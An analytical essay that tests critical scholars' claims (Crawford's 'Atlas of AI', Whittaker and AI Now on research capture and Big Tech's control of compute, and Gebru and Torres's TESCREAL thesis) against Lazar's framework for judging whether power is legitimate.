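# Critical AI scholars on why concentrated corporate power over AI is illegitimate

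## What makes power illegitimate, and Kate Crawford's account of the AI industry

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They choose the training data, the permitted uses, the release dates and the locations of the data centers. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites the finding in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. These companies' decisions affect many people who have never used their products, such as job applicants screened by software and residents near a new data center. What would give a company the right to make decisions about AI that affect everyone?

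Several scholars and advocates hold that the largest companies currently have no such right. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, studies the social and material basis of computing. Meredith Whittaker helped to organise the 2018 employee walkout at Google and became president of the messaging organisation Signal in 2022. Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, a research and policy organisation that began at New York University, in 2017. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and then set up an independent research institute. Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that they think underlie the industry's ambitions.

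Some terms recur in their work. Compute means the chips, data centers and cloud services needed to train and run AI models. Labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI system that could do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some definitions of AGI are based on the range of tasks a system can do and others on the economic value of its work, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

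### Three tests of power

Power can be harmful, unlawful or illegitimate, and these faults can occur separately. Suppose a private firm owns the only bridge into a town. If it neglects repairs and someone is injured, its power is harmful. If it charges more than the legal maximum, its conduct is unlawful. Now suppose the bridge is sound and the toll is fair and legal, but the firm also decides which visitors may enter the town, and the residents cannot appeal. Even if the residents like its choices, they can still object that nobody gave the firm the right to make them. The firm's power is illegitimate because legitimacy depends on whether someone rightly holds and rightly exercises power, rather than on whether its effects are good.

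Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has worked out a way to sort such complaints. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He then separates three questions:

- What is the power used for? The ends must be good enough to justify it.
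- How does the holder exercise it? The power must have limits, the holder must apply public rules consistently, and people must be able to contest decisions and ultimately replace those who make them.
- Who holds it? The holder must have a right to it. Where power governs people, Lazar derives this right from democratic authorisation by the community concerned.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, adopts the scheme and illustrates the "who" question with the example of why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions.

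Writers differ in their vocabulary. Lazar keeps "legitimacy" for the "how" question and uses "authority" for the "who" question, though he notes that most political philosophers call the right to govern legitimacy. In the wide sense, power has to pass both tests to be legitimate. Democratic accountability is a narrower idea, the ability of the people affected by a decision, or their representatives, to demand reasons for it, change it and remove those who made it.

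Lazar (2024) argues in *Lecture I*, which grew out of a Tanner Lecture at Stanford, that good results are generally not enough to make power legitimate. He imagines that A governs B, C and D for good ends. If no procedure binds A, the others remain exposed to A's next mistake or change of heart. If A alone decides which ends are good, the others are neither A's equals nor in charge of their common life. A grave emergency might outweigh these objections, but Lazar expects such cases to be rare. He applies the argument to Facebook's Oversight Board, whose decisions often seem reasonable and whose procedures seem impeccable. In his view, the board lacks the authority to govern because the company decided on its own to create it. He similarly objects that companies trying to align language models with human values work on what the systems do, but settle questions of safety by themselves and out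 of public view.

Some philosophers disagree, holding that using power competently and wisely is enough to make it legitimate. Lazar also considers three replies the companies could give: that their power is small beside a state's, that users can leave, and that governments can regulate them. The option to leave helps a chatbot's customers more than it helps people who live near a data center. The reply about regulation is stronger, because a company operating under laws that an elected legislature can change has at least some authorisation. Much of the dispute is about how well that control works in practice.

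The critics rarely state a formal theory of legitimacy. They describe who gains, who loses and who decides, but often don't state the principle by which these facts make power illegitimate. Lazar says that some critical studies of technology imply that identifying power is enough to criticise it, and he objects that power can also protect the weak from the strong. Testing the critics' arguments therefore requires reconstructing them, and Crawford's book is a natural place to start because it covers the industry most broadly.

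### The argument of "Atlas of AI"

Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, argues that AI is not artificial, because it consists of minerals, fuel, human work and the records of human lives. She also argues that it is not intelligent, because the systems can discern nothing without rules and rewards that people define beforehand, or extensive training on large datasets. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2021), she contrasted her approach with that of a standard textbook, which describes AI as intelligent agents that choose the best possible action. She wanted to know what goes into making AI in the broadest sense, including the hidden labor along the supply chain.

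Crawford uses "AI" to mean a whole industrial formation of politics, labor, culture and capital, and "machine learning" to mean the techniques. She argues that AI at scale takes so much capital that it ends up serving the interests that are already dominant. She therefore calls AI a "registry of power".

Crawford's claim about intelligence is more vulnerable to new developments, because what AI systems can do changes from year to year. Her political case depends little on that claim, since who directs the systems matters more if they prove very capable.

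The chapters start with mines and electricity, then turn to labor, including warehouse staff and the crowdworkers who label data for pennies a task. The chapter on data describes how developers gather selfies, street scenes and old online conversations and treat them as infrastructure, regardless of what they meant to the people in them. In the chapter on classification, Crawford compares the work of Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century craniologist who ranked races by filling skulls with lead shot, with UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 face images whose labels allow two genders and five races, one of them "Others". She asks who gets to choose such categories and on what basis, which is Lazar's "who" question. A chapter on emotion recognition disputes the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that faces directly reveal a small set of universal emotions. Tools that rely on this theory are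 nevertheless used in hiring, education and policing. The chapter on the state draws on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and traces how intelligence methods spread to police departments and other local agencies.

### Silver Peak and the use of energy

Silver Peak, Nevada, has about 125 inhabitants and is on the edge of a huge underground lake of lithium brine. Pumps bring the brine to the surface, where it evaporates in open green ponds. When Crawford visited, this was the only operating lithium mine in the United States, and by the most optimistic estimate it would last another forty years. Nearby are the ruins of Blair, a town founded by a gold-mining company in 1906 and almost deserted by 1918. Crawford argues that mining is profitable because other people, some of them not yet born, bear its costs, and that people in the cities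 that grow rich on it can forget where the wealth came from. She sees San Francisco's technology boom as repeating its gold and silver boom.

The lithium mine is weaker evidence about AI in particular than it looks, because most of the demand Crawford describes comes from electric cars. By her figures, a smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium, while a Tesla Model S battery contains about 138 pounds, as much as some 7,000 phones. Tesla alone uses half of the world's lithium hydroxide. Data centers do need batteries for backup power, but the whole mine counts as part of AI only under Crawford's very wide definition of the term.

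Electricity is a more direct link. Crawford wrote that the carbon footprint of the world's computing had already matched that of aviation at its height and was growing faster. She also cited forecasts that the technology sector would produce 14 percent of global greenhouse emissions by 2040 and that data centers' electricity demand would rise about fifteenfold by 2030. Daly reports International Energy Agency figures that now allow a partial check. They show that the world's data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity use rose 3 percent. Use grew even faster at data centers focused on AI.

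These figures support Crawford on the direction of the trend, but the fifteenfold forecast looks too high. Over the decade from 2020, it would require growth of about 31 percent a year, while ten years at the 2025 rate would give slightly less than a fivefold rise. The agency's percentages also don't settle whether her emissions forecast is right, since emissions depend on how utilities generate the power.

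Crawford's claim about secrecy matters more for legitimacy than the totals do. She writes that the exact energy use of the companies' AI models is unknown because the companies guard the information. If so, people who share a power grid or a river with a data center cannot contest a decision whose terms they cannot see, and the companies fail the "how" test whatever the figure is. Public ownership evidently does not guarantee accountability, since one of her most detailed examples of secrecy is a public body. The NSA at first refused to release water records for its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, a drought-stricken area where the center used an estimated 1.7 million gallons a day.

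### "The rate" at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, covers 1.2 million square feet. Robots carry shelves of goods to the workers, who pick and pack them in ten-hour shifts, with an unpaid thirty-minute meal break and no more than fifteen minutes off task. Crawford saw many workers in knee braces, elbow bandages and wrist guards. When she mentioned this, her guide said the vending machines stocked painkillers. Amazon also told visitors about its minimum wage of $15 an hour, and the guide said unions were unnecessary because workers had many chances to speak to managers. On her way out, Crawford passed a screen of workers' messages, where many complained about schedule changes and missed family occasions and management gave stock replies.

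Amazon's "rate", its measure of how much each worker does in a given time, drives the pace of work. Abdi Muse, the director of a Minneapolis organisation that supports East African workers, told Crawford that Amazon fired people whose rate dropped three times, however long they had worked there. About sixty workers walked out of a delivery center in Eagan, Minnesota. Amazon's representatives eventually agreed to discuss many issues, but Muse said they would not discuss the rate because it was the company's business model. Executives and engineers in Seattle had set the rate, and local supervisors had no power to make concessions.

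The three tests apply clearly here. Whether the ends justify the rate is debatable, since fast delivery and steady wages must be weighed against injuries. The workers have a clearer case on the "how" question, because they could complain about almost anything except the rule that mattered most. On the "who" question, the people who set the rule did not answer to those who worked under it. Amazon could reply that the workers accepted the job and may leave it. Lazar cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that firms, like states, issue orders under threat and should meet the same standards. A reader who rejects Anderson's comparison will see a hard and perhaps unfair bargain, but will not conclude that Amazon lacked the authority to set the rule. The evidence is limited to Crawford's visits and an organiser's testimony, which cannot establish how common the injuries were.

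### From hidden costs to a missing right

Crawford concludes that AI systems are expressions of power that emerge from wider economic and political forces, and that they increase profits and centralise control for those who wield them. Her material gives this description considerable support, but it does not follow that the people who run the industry lack the right to do so. Steelworks and car factories also cause harms that buyers never see, and the usual remedy is to make the producer disclose, reduce or pay for them. A steelmaker that pollutes a river may still be entitled to make steel, though it owes something to the people downstream.

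Two further premises would help to get from harm to illegitimacy. One is that the people harmed cannot discover or contest the harm, which turns a complaint about harm into a complaint about how companies use their power. The other is that the companies govern people as well as harming them. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the basic norms of an institution or community, and he thinks the "who" question is especially stringent when power is used to govern. Setting the rate for a workforce is governing in this sense, and fixing the categories by which software sorts applicants arguably is too, but buying lithium is not. Crawford's evidence supports a charge of illegitimacy against some parts of the industry and a charge of harm against others, but she does not distinguish the two charges.

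Reviewers mostly raised other objections. The book won the Society for the History of Technology's *Sally Hacker Prize 2022* (2022), and the prize citation commends Crawford for carefully mapping utopian and dystopian assumptions about AI. A review from AI and Faith, an organisation concerned with religion and the ethics of technology, judged the book strong as critique but found its individual criticisms not radically different from those in popular magazines. It also found the habit of illustrating each problem with a reported story occasionally stilted. Still, it said the familiar criticisms gain force when Crawford joins them in a single narrative, which seems a fair account of what the book adds.

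Crawford's discussion of remedies bears more directly on legitimacy. She distrusts ethics frameworks, of which Europe alone had 128 in 2019, because hardly anyone can enforce them and companies that regulate themselves decide what the frameworks require. She also distrusts proposals to democratise AI, which she likens to democratising weapons manufacturing in the service of peace. She instead proposes a "politics of refusal", in which people first ask why AI should be used for a given purpose at all. On this view, public authorisation would do little to make the industry's power legitimate, because the infrastructure favours central control. Lazar disagrees. He thinks that those who govern through algorithms can in principle justify their power, and that such power is needed to keep people's online dealings free and equal.

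Crawford's own examples of refusal fit Lazar's position rather well. They include bans on facial recognition and the dismantling of predictive policing, mostly in well-resourced cities such as San Francisco and Portland, Oregon. An elected city council that bans a use of AI is exercising democratic control over it, though only for that use and in that city.

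## Corporate control of AI resources, research and regulation: Whittaker in 2021 and AI Now in 2023

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) and *Confronting Tech Power* (AI Now Institute, 2023) both start from the premise that modern AI runs on data and compute that a few firms own. A city council that wants to ban a use of AI needs someone to explain what the technology does, and Whittaker argued that the researchers who could do this increasingly depend on the companies they study. The AI Now report addressed the regulators' side of the problem.

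The premise that a few firms control AI's inputs has held up well, though different firms control different stages. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) described a supply chain that one firm or a handful of firms monopolise at key points. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Neither company belongs to Big Tech, AI Now's shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft.

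### AlexNet and the dependence of universities

Whittaker begins with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from the University of Toronto that far outperformed its rivals in 2012. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker later wrote in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) that AlexNet combined graphics processors, a large neural network and a dataset that was large for its time, building on decades of earlier work. Companies that sold targeted advertising were best placed to use this approach because they already had huge stores of data and the computers to process them. Whittaker concluded that the decade's celebrated "advances" came mainly from these concentrated resources rather than fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

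This claim is too strong as history. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a new idea when Google researchers published it in 2017. Better methods can also replace a lot of compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, because its developers pruned and curated the training data. In a blog post also titled *The steep cost of capture*, Akshay Shah (2025) adds that scaling was a discovery too. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

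Whittaker's political argument can still hold after these corrections. If a new method works only on a cluster of chips that costs billions of dollars, the owner of the cluster still decides who may use it. The corrections matter more for the remedy, because if new methods keep reducing the compute a good model needs, universities could recover some of their position in AI research without a change in the law.

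According to Whittaker, after 2012 money and prestige went to the research that used the most data and compute, and university groups that wanted to compete had to get those resources from industry. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a trade-press summary of her essay, lists some of the resulting ties: company-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US public research funder, to define "fairness". Whittaker calls this capture, meaning researchers or regulators come to depend on the industry they should be examining.

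### Gebru's dismissal and the Cold War comparison

Companies can then reward some critics and punish others. Whittaker argues that companies fund their weakest critics, often AI ethics institutes that take the industry's present form for granted. Companies also promote technical remedies such as "AI bias bounties", which are rewards for finding discriminatory behavior in software. Such schemes make engineers the judges of bias and leave out scholars who study race and economic power.

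Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known case of punishment. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from web text and produce fluent language without understanding it. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. The company's stated objection was that the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her, as does Biometric Update.

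On either account, Google decided whether its own staff could publish criticism of a technology it was selling. Whittaker also cites a Reuters report from the same month that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" about AI. But the paper still appeared in 2021 and became one of the most cited criticisms of language models. Foundations gave $3.7 million to the independent institute Gebru set up. The episode is good evidence that an employee can lose her job for such criticism, but weaker evidence that the public never hears it.

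Whittaker finds a precedent in the Cold War, when the US military's money and influence shaped what universities studied and dissenters suffered for it. She cites, for example, a 1992 news story about the Army's accusation that a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defense program, had falsified his credentials. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) instead draw a comparison with the tobacco industry, which used research funding to look responsible, influence scientists' questions and find receptive academics. The tobacco comparison suggests that public money would solve the problem, but the Cold War comparison suggests it would not, because the military was a public body under elected politicians and still distorted research.

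### Industry's share of research

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured how much AI research companies fund, using the funding acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry funded less than 2 percent of the papers in 2015, about 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Industry-funded papers had more influence, with 12 percent of them highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none.

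A share of 9 percent sounds too small for capture, though it is only a lower bound because acknowledgments miss authors who work for a company and have no grant to acknowledge. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, add another reason for caution about Whittaker's claim. Among about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, they found that universities still produced the most, and that academics and industry researchers wrote together less often than random pairing would predict.

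Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, or over 90 percent, while universities produced one on their own. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but it covers the systems that people argue about. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Universities can therefore write most of the papers and still be unable to build or reproduce the systems the papers are about. This supports Whittaker's claim of dependence better than the funding figures do.

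It is harder to establish whether dependence changes what researchers study. The closest evidence comes from a neighboring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49 percent of the articles had recent ties to social media companies, but a reader could identify such ties in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles with no declared competing interests, 42 percent had ties. Industry-linked papers were over-represented in work on misinformation, much of it about people who share false headlines, and scarce in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

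This is roughly the pattern Whittaker would predict, though companies may instead be supporting academics who already prefer certain topics. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI, where corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing and gives less attention to bias in systems already in use.

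### The argument over a public research cloud

As a remedy, Congress ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academics. In an opinion article in The Hill, supporters argued that the government should buy researchers time on commercial clouds at first, while it built public computing for the long term.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) cited Whittaker's essay in a joint submission to the task force and doubted that the public stage would ever arrive. They saw no realistic way to build such a resource in the short or medium term without the large companies, which supply the software tools as well as the machines. They also pointed out that the national commission backing the plan was led by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The director of Stanford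 HAI, another supporter, had called building a government facility a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. Whittaker told FedScoop, in *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, that the plan amounted to "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". She and her colleagues wanted the money to go instead to neglected disciplines, scholarships and forums for people whom AI systems had harmed.

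The task force nevertheless asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource*. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) report in *Open Science, Closed Models* that the resource still lacks permanent authorisation in law. They also partly test the objection. They analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models and compared the authors' funding with how they used the models. Authors who received cloud credits from companies were less likely to work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and did not otherwise do more with AI. Authors with hardware or supercomputer allocations were more likely both to work with open-weight models and to build on the models they used.

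These associations may not be causal, because a researcher who already plans to use a closed model has good reason to apply for credits. Still, they suggest that a public supercomputer and a voucher for Amazon's cloud lead to different kinds of research, which supports Whittaker's objection to renting from the companies but weakens her case against shared infrastructure itself.

### "Confronting Tech Power"

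Kak and Myers West (2023) wrote *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, usually known by its subtitle, *Confronting Tech Power*, for regulators. Several AI Now members had recently advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Kak and Myers West declared, "There is no AI without Big Tech," and described three advantages behind Big Tech's dominance.

The data advantage belongs to firms that observe the most behavior and can buy other firms to observe more. The compute advantage belongs to the few firms that own the infrastructure everyone else rents. Firms can use control over such resources against rivals. For example, AI Now cites Microsoft's threat to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing competitors to GPT-4. The geopolitical advantage depends more on argument than on ownership. If politicians regard the companies as national assets in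 a race with China, they will treat any limit on these companies as a loss to the country.

AI Now's first priority is to make companies demonstrate that they are not doing harm, as makers of food and medicine must. At present a journalist, a victim or a regulator has to discover the harm, while the company holds most of the evidence. If companies bore the burden of proof, secrecy would hurt them, because they could not sell a system without showing it to be safe. This would directly address the ignorance that worried Whittaker. But Google can afford a long approval process more easily than a new competitor can, so the rule might protect the firms it targets, contrary to AI Now's own goals.

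Bright-line rules are flat prohibitions that need no case-by-case assessment, so they do not require a regulator to understand each new product or to find an expert without industry ties. AI Now would bar emotion recognition, especially at work, and set firm limits on automated hiring and firing. Like the city bans that Crawford cites, such bans would carry the authority of an elected body. However, they would also rule out any harmless or useful versions of the technology.

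The other priorities concern strategy. AI Now wants officials to coordinate privacy and competition policy, because companies can use one to undermine the other. For instance, it predicted that Google's Privacy Sandbox, which the company presented as a privacy measure, would strengthen Google's ability to collect data and weaken its competitors. Google later retired most of the project. AI Now also urges advocates to notice when industry has stripped a reform of its substance, and to use worker organising and shareholder pressure as well as legislation. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, used shareholder proposals to seek a ban on Microsoft's sale of facial recognition to governments.

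### Washington's law and the case against audits

AI Now cites Washington state's facial recognition law as an example of a hollowed-out reform. Many advocates wanted to ban police use of the technology, but in 2020 the legislature passed a bill, supported by Microsoft, that required audits and consultation with affected groups. In AI Now's reading, companies had learned to endorse mild regulation to head off strong regulation. Audits can detect whether a system recognises some faces less accurately than others, which a company can then improve, but they can't determine whether the police should have the system at all.

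AI Now also objects that audits leave outsiders responsible for finding harms, that nobody has agreed on standards, and that a new industry sells audits to the companies it assesses. The Washington example is less one-sided than AI Now suggests, since the statute also limited the police by requiring a warrant for ongoing surveillance in most circumstances. AI Now credits independent testing with exposing many failures, but it opposes making audits the main policy in place of prohibitions. Whittaker had made the same point to FedScoop, calling audits "just the floor".

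### "Barnacles on the hull of Big Tech"

In 2023, AI Now described AI startups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", firms that rented its servers and competed to be acquired by it. The second part of that description does not fit Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. The same month, Fortune reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

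Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It is independently owned but still relies heavily on compute.

A supplier with such a large customer also depends on that customer. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the market chapter of its 2025 report, acknowledges that partnerships between labs and cloud companies were moving from exclusivity toward mutual dependence. Under the terms AI Now described, OpenAI could use other clouds, but Microsoft kept a 20 percent share of its revenue. The chapter also called AI an unproven technology with "little market demand". That judgment is out of date, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. But the labs' success does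 little to refute the critics' larger argument, because it creates more powerful companies without giving the public any more say over them. A policy aimed only at the five Big Tech firms would miss these labs.

Cheap open-weight models pose a different challenge because they might let people do without the large companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent. AI Now replied that frontier work still needs enormous compute, that models that reason at length use more of it per answer, and that cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it. Cloud companies profit from the shortage if compute stays scarce, and sell more products at lower cost if it becomes cheap.

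The reply is persuasive about revenue, but an argument in which the cloud companies win in every case is hard to test. It also leaves out that users can run an open-weight model on any suitable machine and keep it when the developer changes its terms. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that openness allows some outside scrutiny and reuse, but conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. Research habits so far support their conclusion. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that in the Global South, the share of AI-using papers that relied on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10 percent, although downloadable alternatives were plentiful. China had the lowest share and the most public funding, which suggests that public money can reduce this dependence.

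### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

By late 2026 some labs had adopted practices that resemble what AI Now asked for. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described its use of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. The company now requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release, and says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This reverses the arrangement AI Now criticised, because OpenAI must argue that its own model is safe instead of leaving outsiders to find the harm.

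But OpenAI itself sets the standard for that case, judges the evidence and decides on the release, and it could relax any of these rules without asking anyone. A drug company, by contrast, submits its evidence to an agency that wrote the standard and can refuse approval.

Evaluators from other organizations give the labs an outside view. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

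These evaluators can see far more than a conventional auditor, and their right to publish partly addresses Whittaker's complaint that the public lacks knowledge. They are also more exposed to the capture she described, because they need the company's continued permission to work. A critical report could embarrass a lab into postponing a model, but the evaluators have no power to stop the release. Meeting AI Now's demand for proof would require a regulator with that power and a law specifying what the company must prove.

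## Gebru and Torres on the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI

Whittaker and AI Now explain how a few companies came to control AI's resources. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and Torres ask why companies use those resources to pursue AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the goal of AGI descends from the eugenics movement in Britain and the United States. It also makes a separate engineering argument that builders should make systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose.

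The historical argument mainly concerns the goals companies use their power to pursue, and who chose those goals. The engineering argument concerns how companies use that power, because outsiders can hardly hold a product to a standard if its maker has never specified what it is for.

### Seven movements under one name

The acronym began as a shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with both authors, the example was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom had ties to so many of the movements that spelling them out, for him and then for everyone else in the paper, became unmanageable. The seven parts, as sympathisers and opponents alike describe them, are:

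- **Transhumanism:** people can and should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, for example to live much longer or gain new senses.
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988, that expects intelligence and order to expand without limit.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI will surpass human intelligence fairly soon, and change will then become too fast for people to follow.
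- **Cosmism:** in its modern form, the belief that sentient AIs and uploaded human minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning and takes a strong interest in AI.
- **Effective altruism:** a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible with limited resources.
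- **Longtermism:** the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, since so many people could live then.

According to Jaiswal (2025), whose summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* shares the paper's title, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found four reasons to treat the seven ideologies as one bundle.

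The movements share origins and members. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with current knowledge, was also an Extropian and later founded LessWrong.

They also share visions of paradise and doom, in which an AGI with the right values could solve all our problems and one with the wrong values would destroy us. Gebru and Torres point out that prominent people who warn of such destruction still consider the possible benefits worth the risk.

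The evidence of discriminatory attitudes mostly concerns intelligence and IQ. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists several of the paper's examples. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In 2002, Bostrom counted "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, as an existential risk. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric called PELTIV for scoring people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, it deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120.

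Wealthy supporters give the movements their influence. The paper names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. It estimates that such current and former billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

### From Galton to AGI

Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. Francis Galton and other early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movements that welcomed this a second wave of eugenics.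 Some transhumanists then turned to AI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", wanted to create "transhuman AGI". In Gebru and Torres's account, AGI takes the place of the superior humans whom eugenicists had hoped to breed.

Huxley's part in both movements is well documented, but the last step, from transhumanism to AGI, is weaker. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace the ambition to match human intelligence with machines at least as far back as the Dartmouth conference. Its organisers wrote their proposal in 1955, two years before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and more than thirty years before the Extropians organised. Transhumanists gave an existing goal a new name and some early funding. For example, Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and Musk co-founded OpenAI.

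A historian could instead look for eugenic ideas in the concept of general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* reviews the long-standing criticism that tests of general intelligence are racist and ableist, and notes that some AI researchers look for an equivalent measure for machines. This approach would not depend on what Bostrom or Goertzel believed.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the people in the bundle disagree about the most important question, whether to pursue AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Someone can also accept one of the beliefs without the others. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan mainly criticizes Torres's other writings, and says that Torres rarely separates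 what people believe from the assumptions behind their conversations.

Brennan nevertheless concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to the way Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted, an agreement that a medieval peasant would notice before their disagreements. If Brennan is right, the acronym describes a shared background reasonably well, but it can't be used to predict what any particular person with that background wants companies or governments to do.

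James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, attacked the idea more fiercely in 2023, before the full paper came out. They called the bundle a conspiracy theory that turns a varied set of philosophies into a single reactionary plot by Silicon Valley's elite, and they made the same case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the flaws of these philosophies. Hughes is himself something of a counterexample, a transhumanist who has long argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancement and make it available to everyone.

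Calling the 2024 paper a "conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because it relies largely on public memberships, publications and donations, and its argument does not depend on a secret plan. Gebru and Torres also have an answer to the charge that they lump people together. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these ideologies and may not know how close they are to them, but they claim that the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI.

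This reply meets the objection that an engineer may never have heard of cosmism, but it makes the causal claim harder to check. Checking it would mean asking whether companies would still pursue AGI if the believers left. In 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously, the answer may well have been no. In 2026 a lab can earn billions of dollars a quarter from general models, and commercial ambition is enough to explain why it builds the next one. The history therefore explains the labs' founding better than their present conduct.

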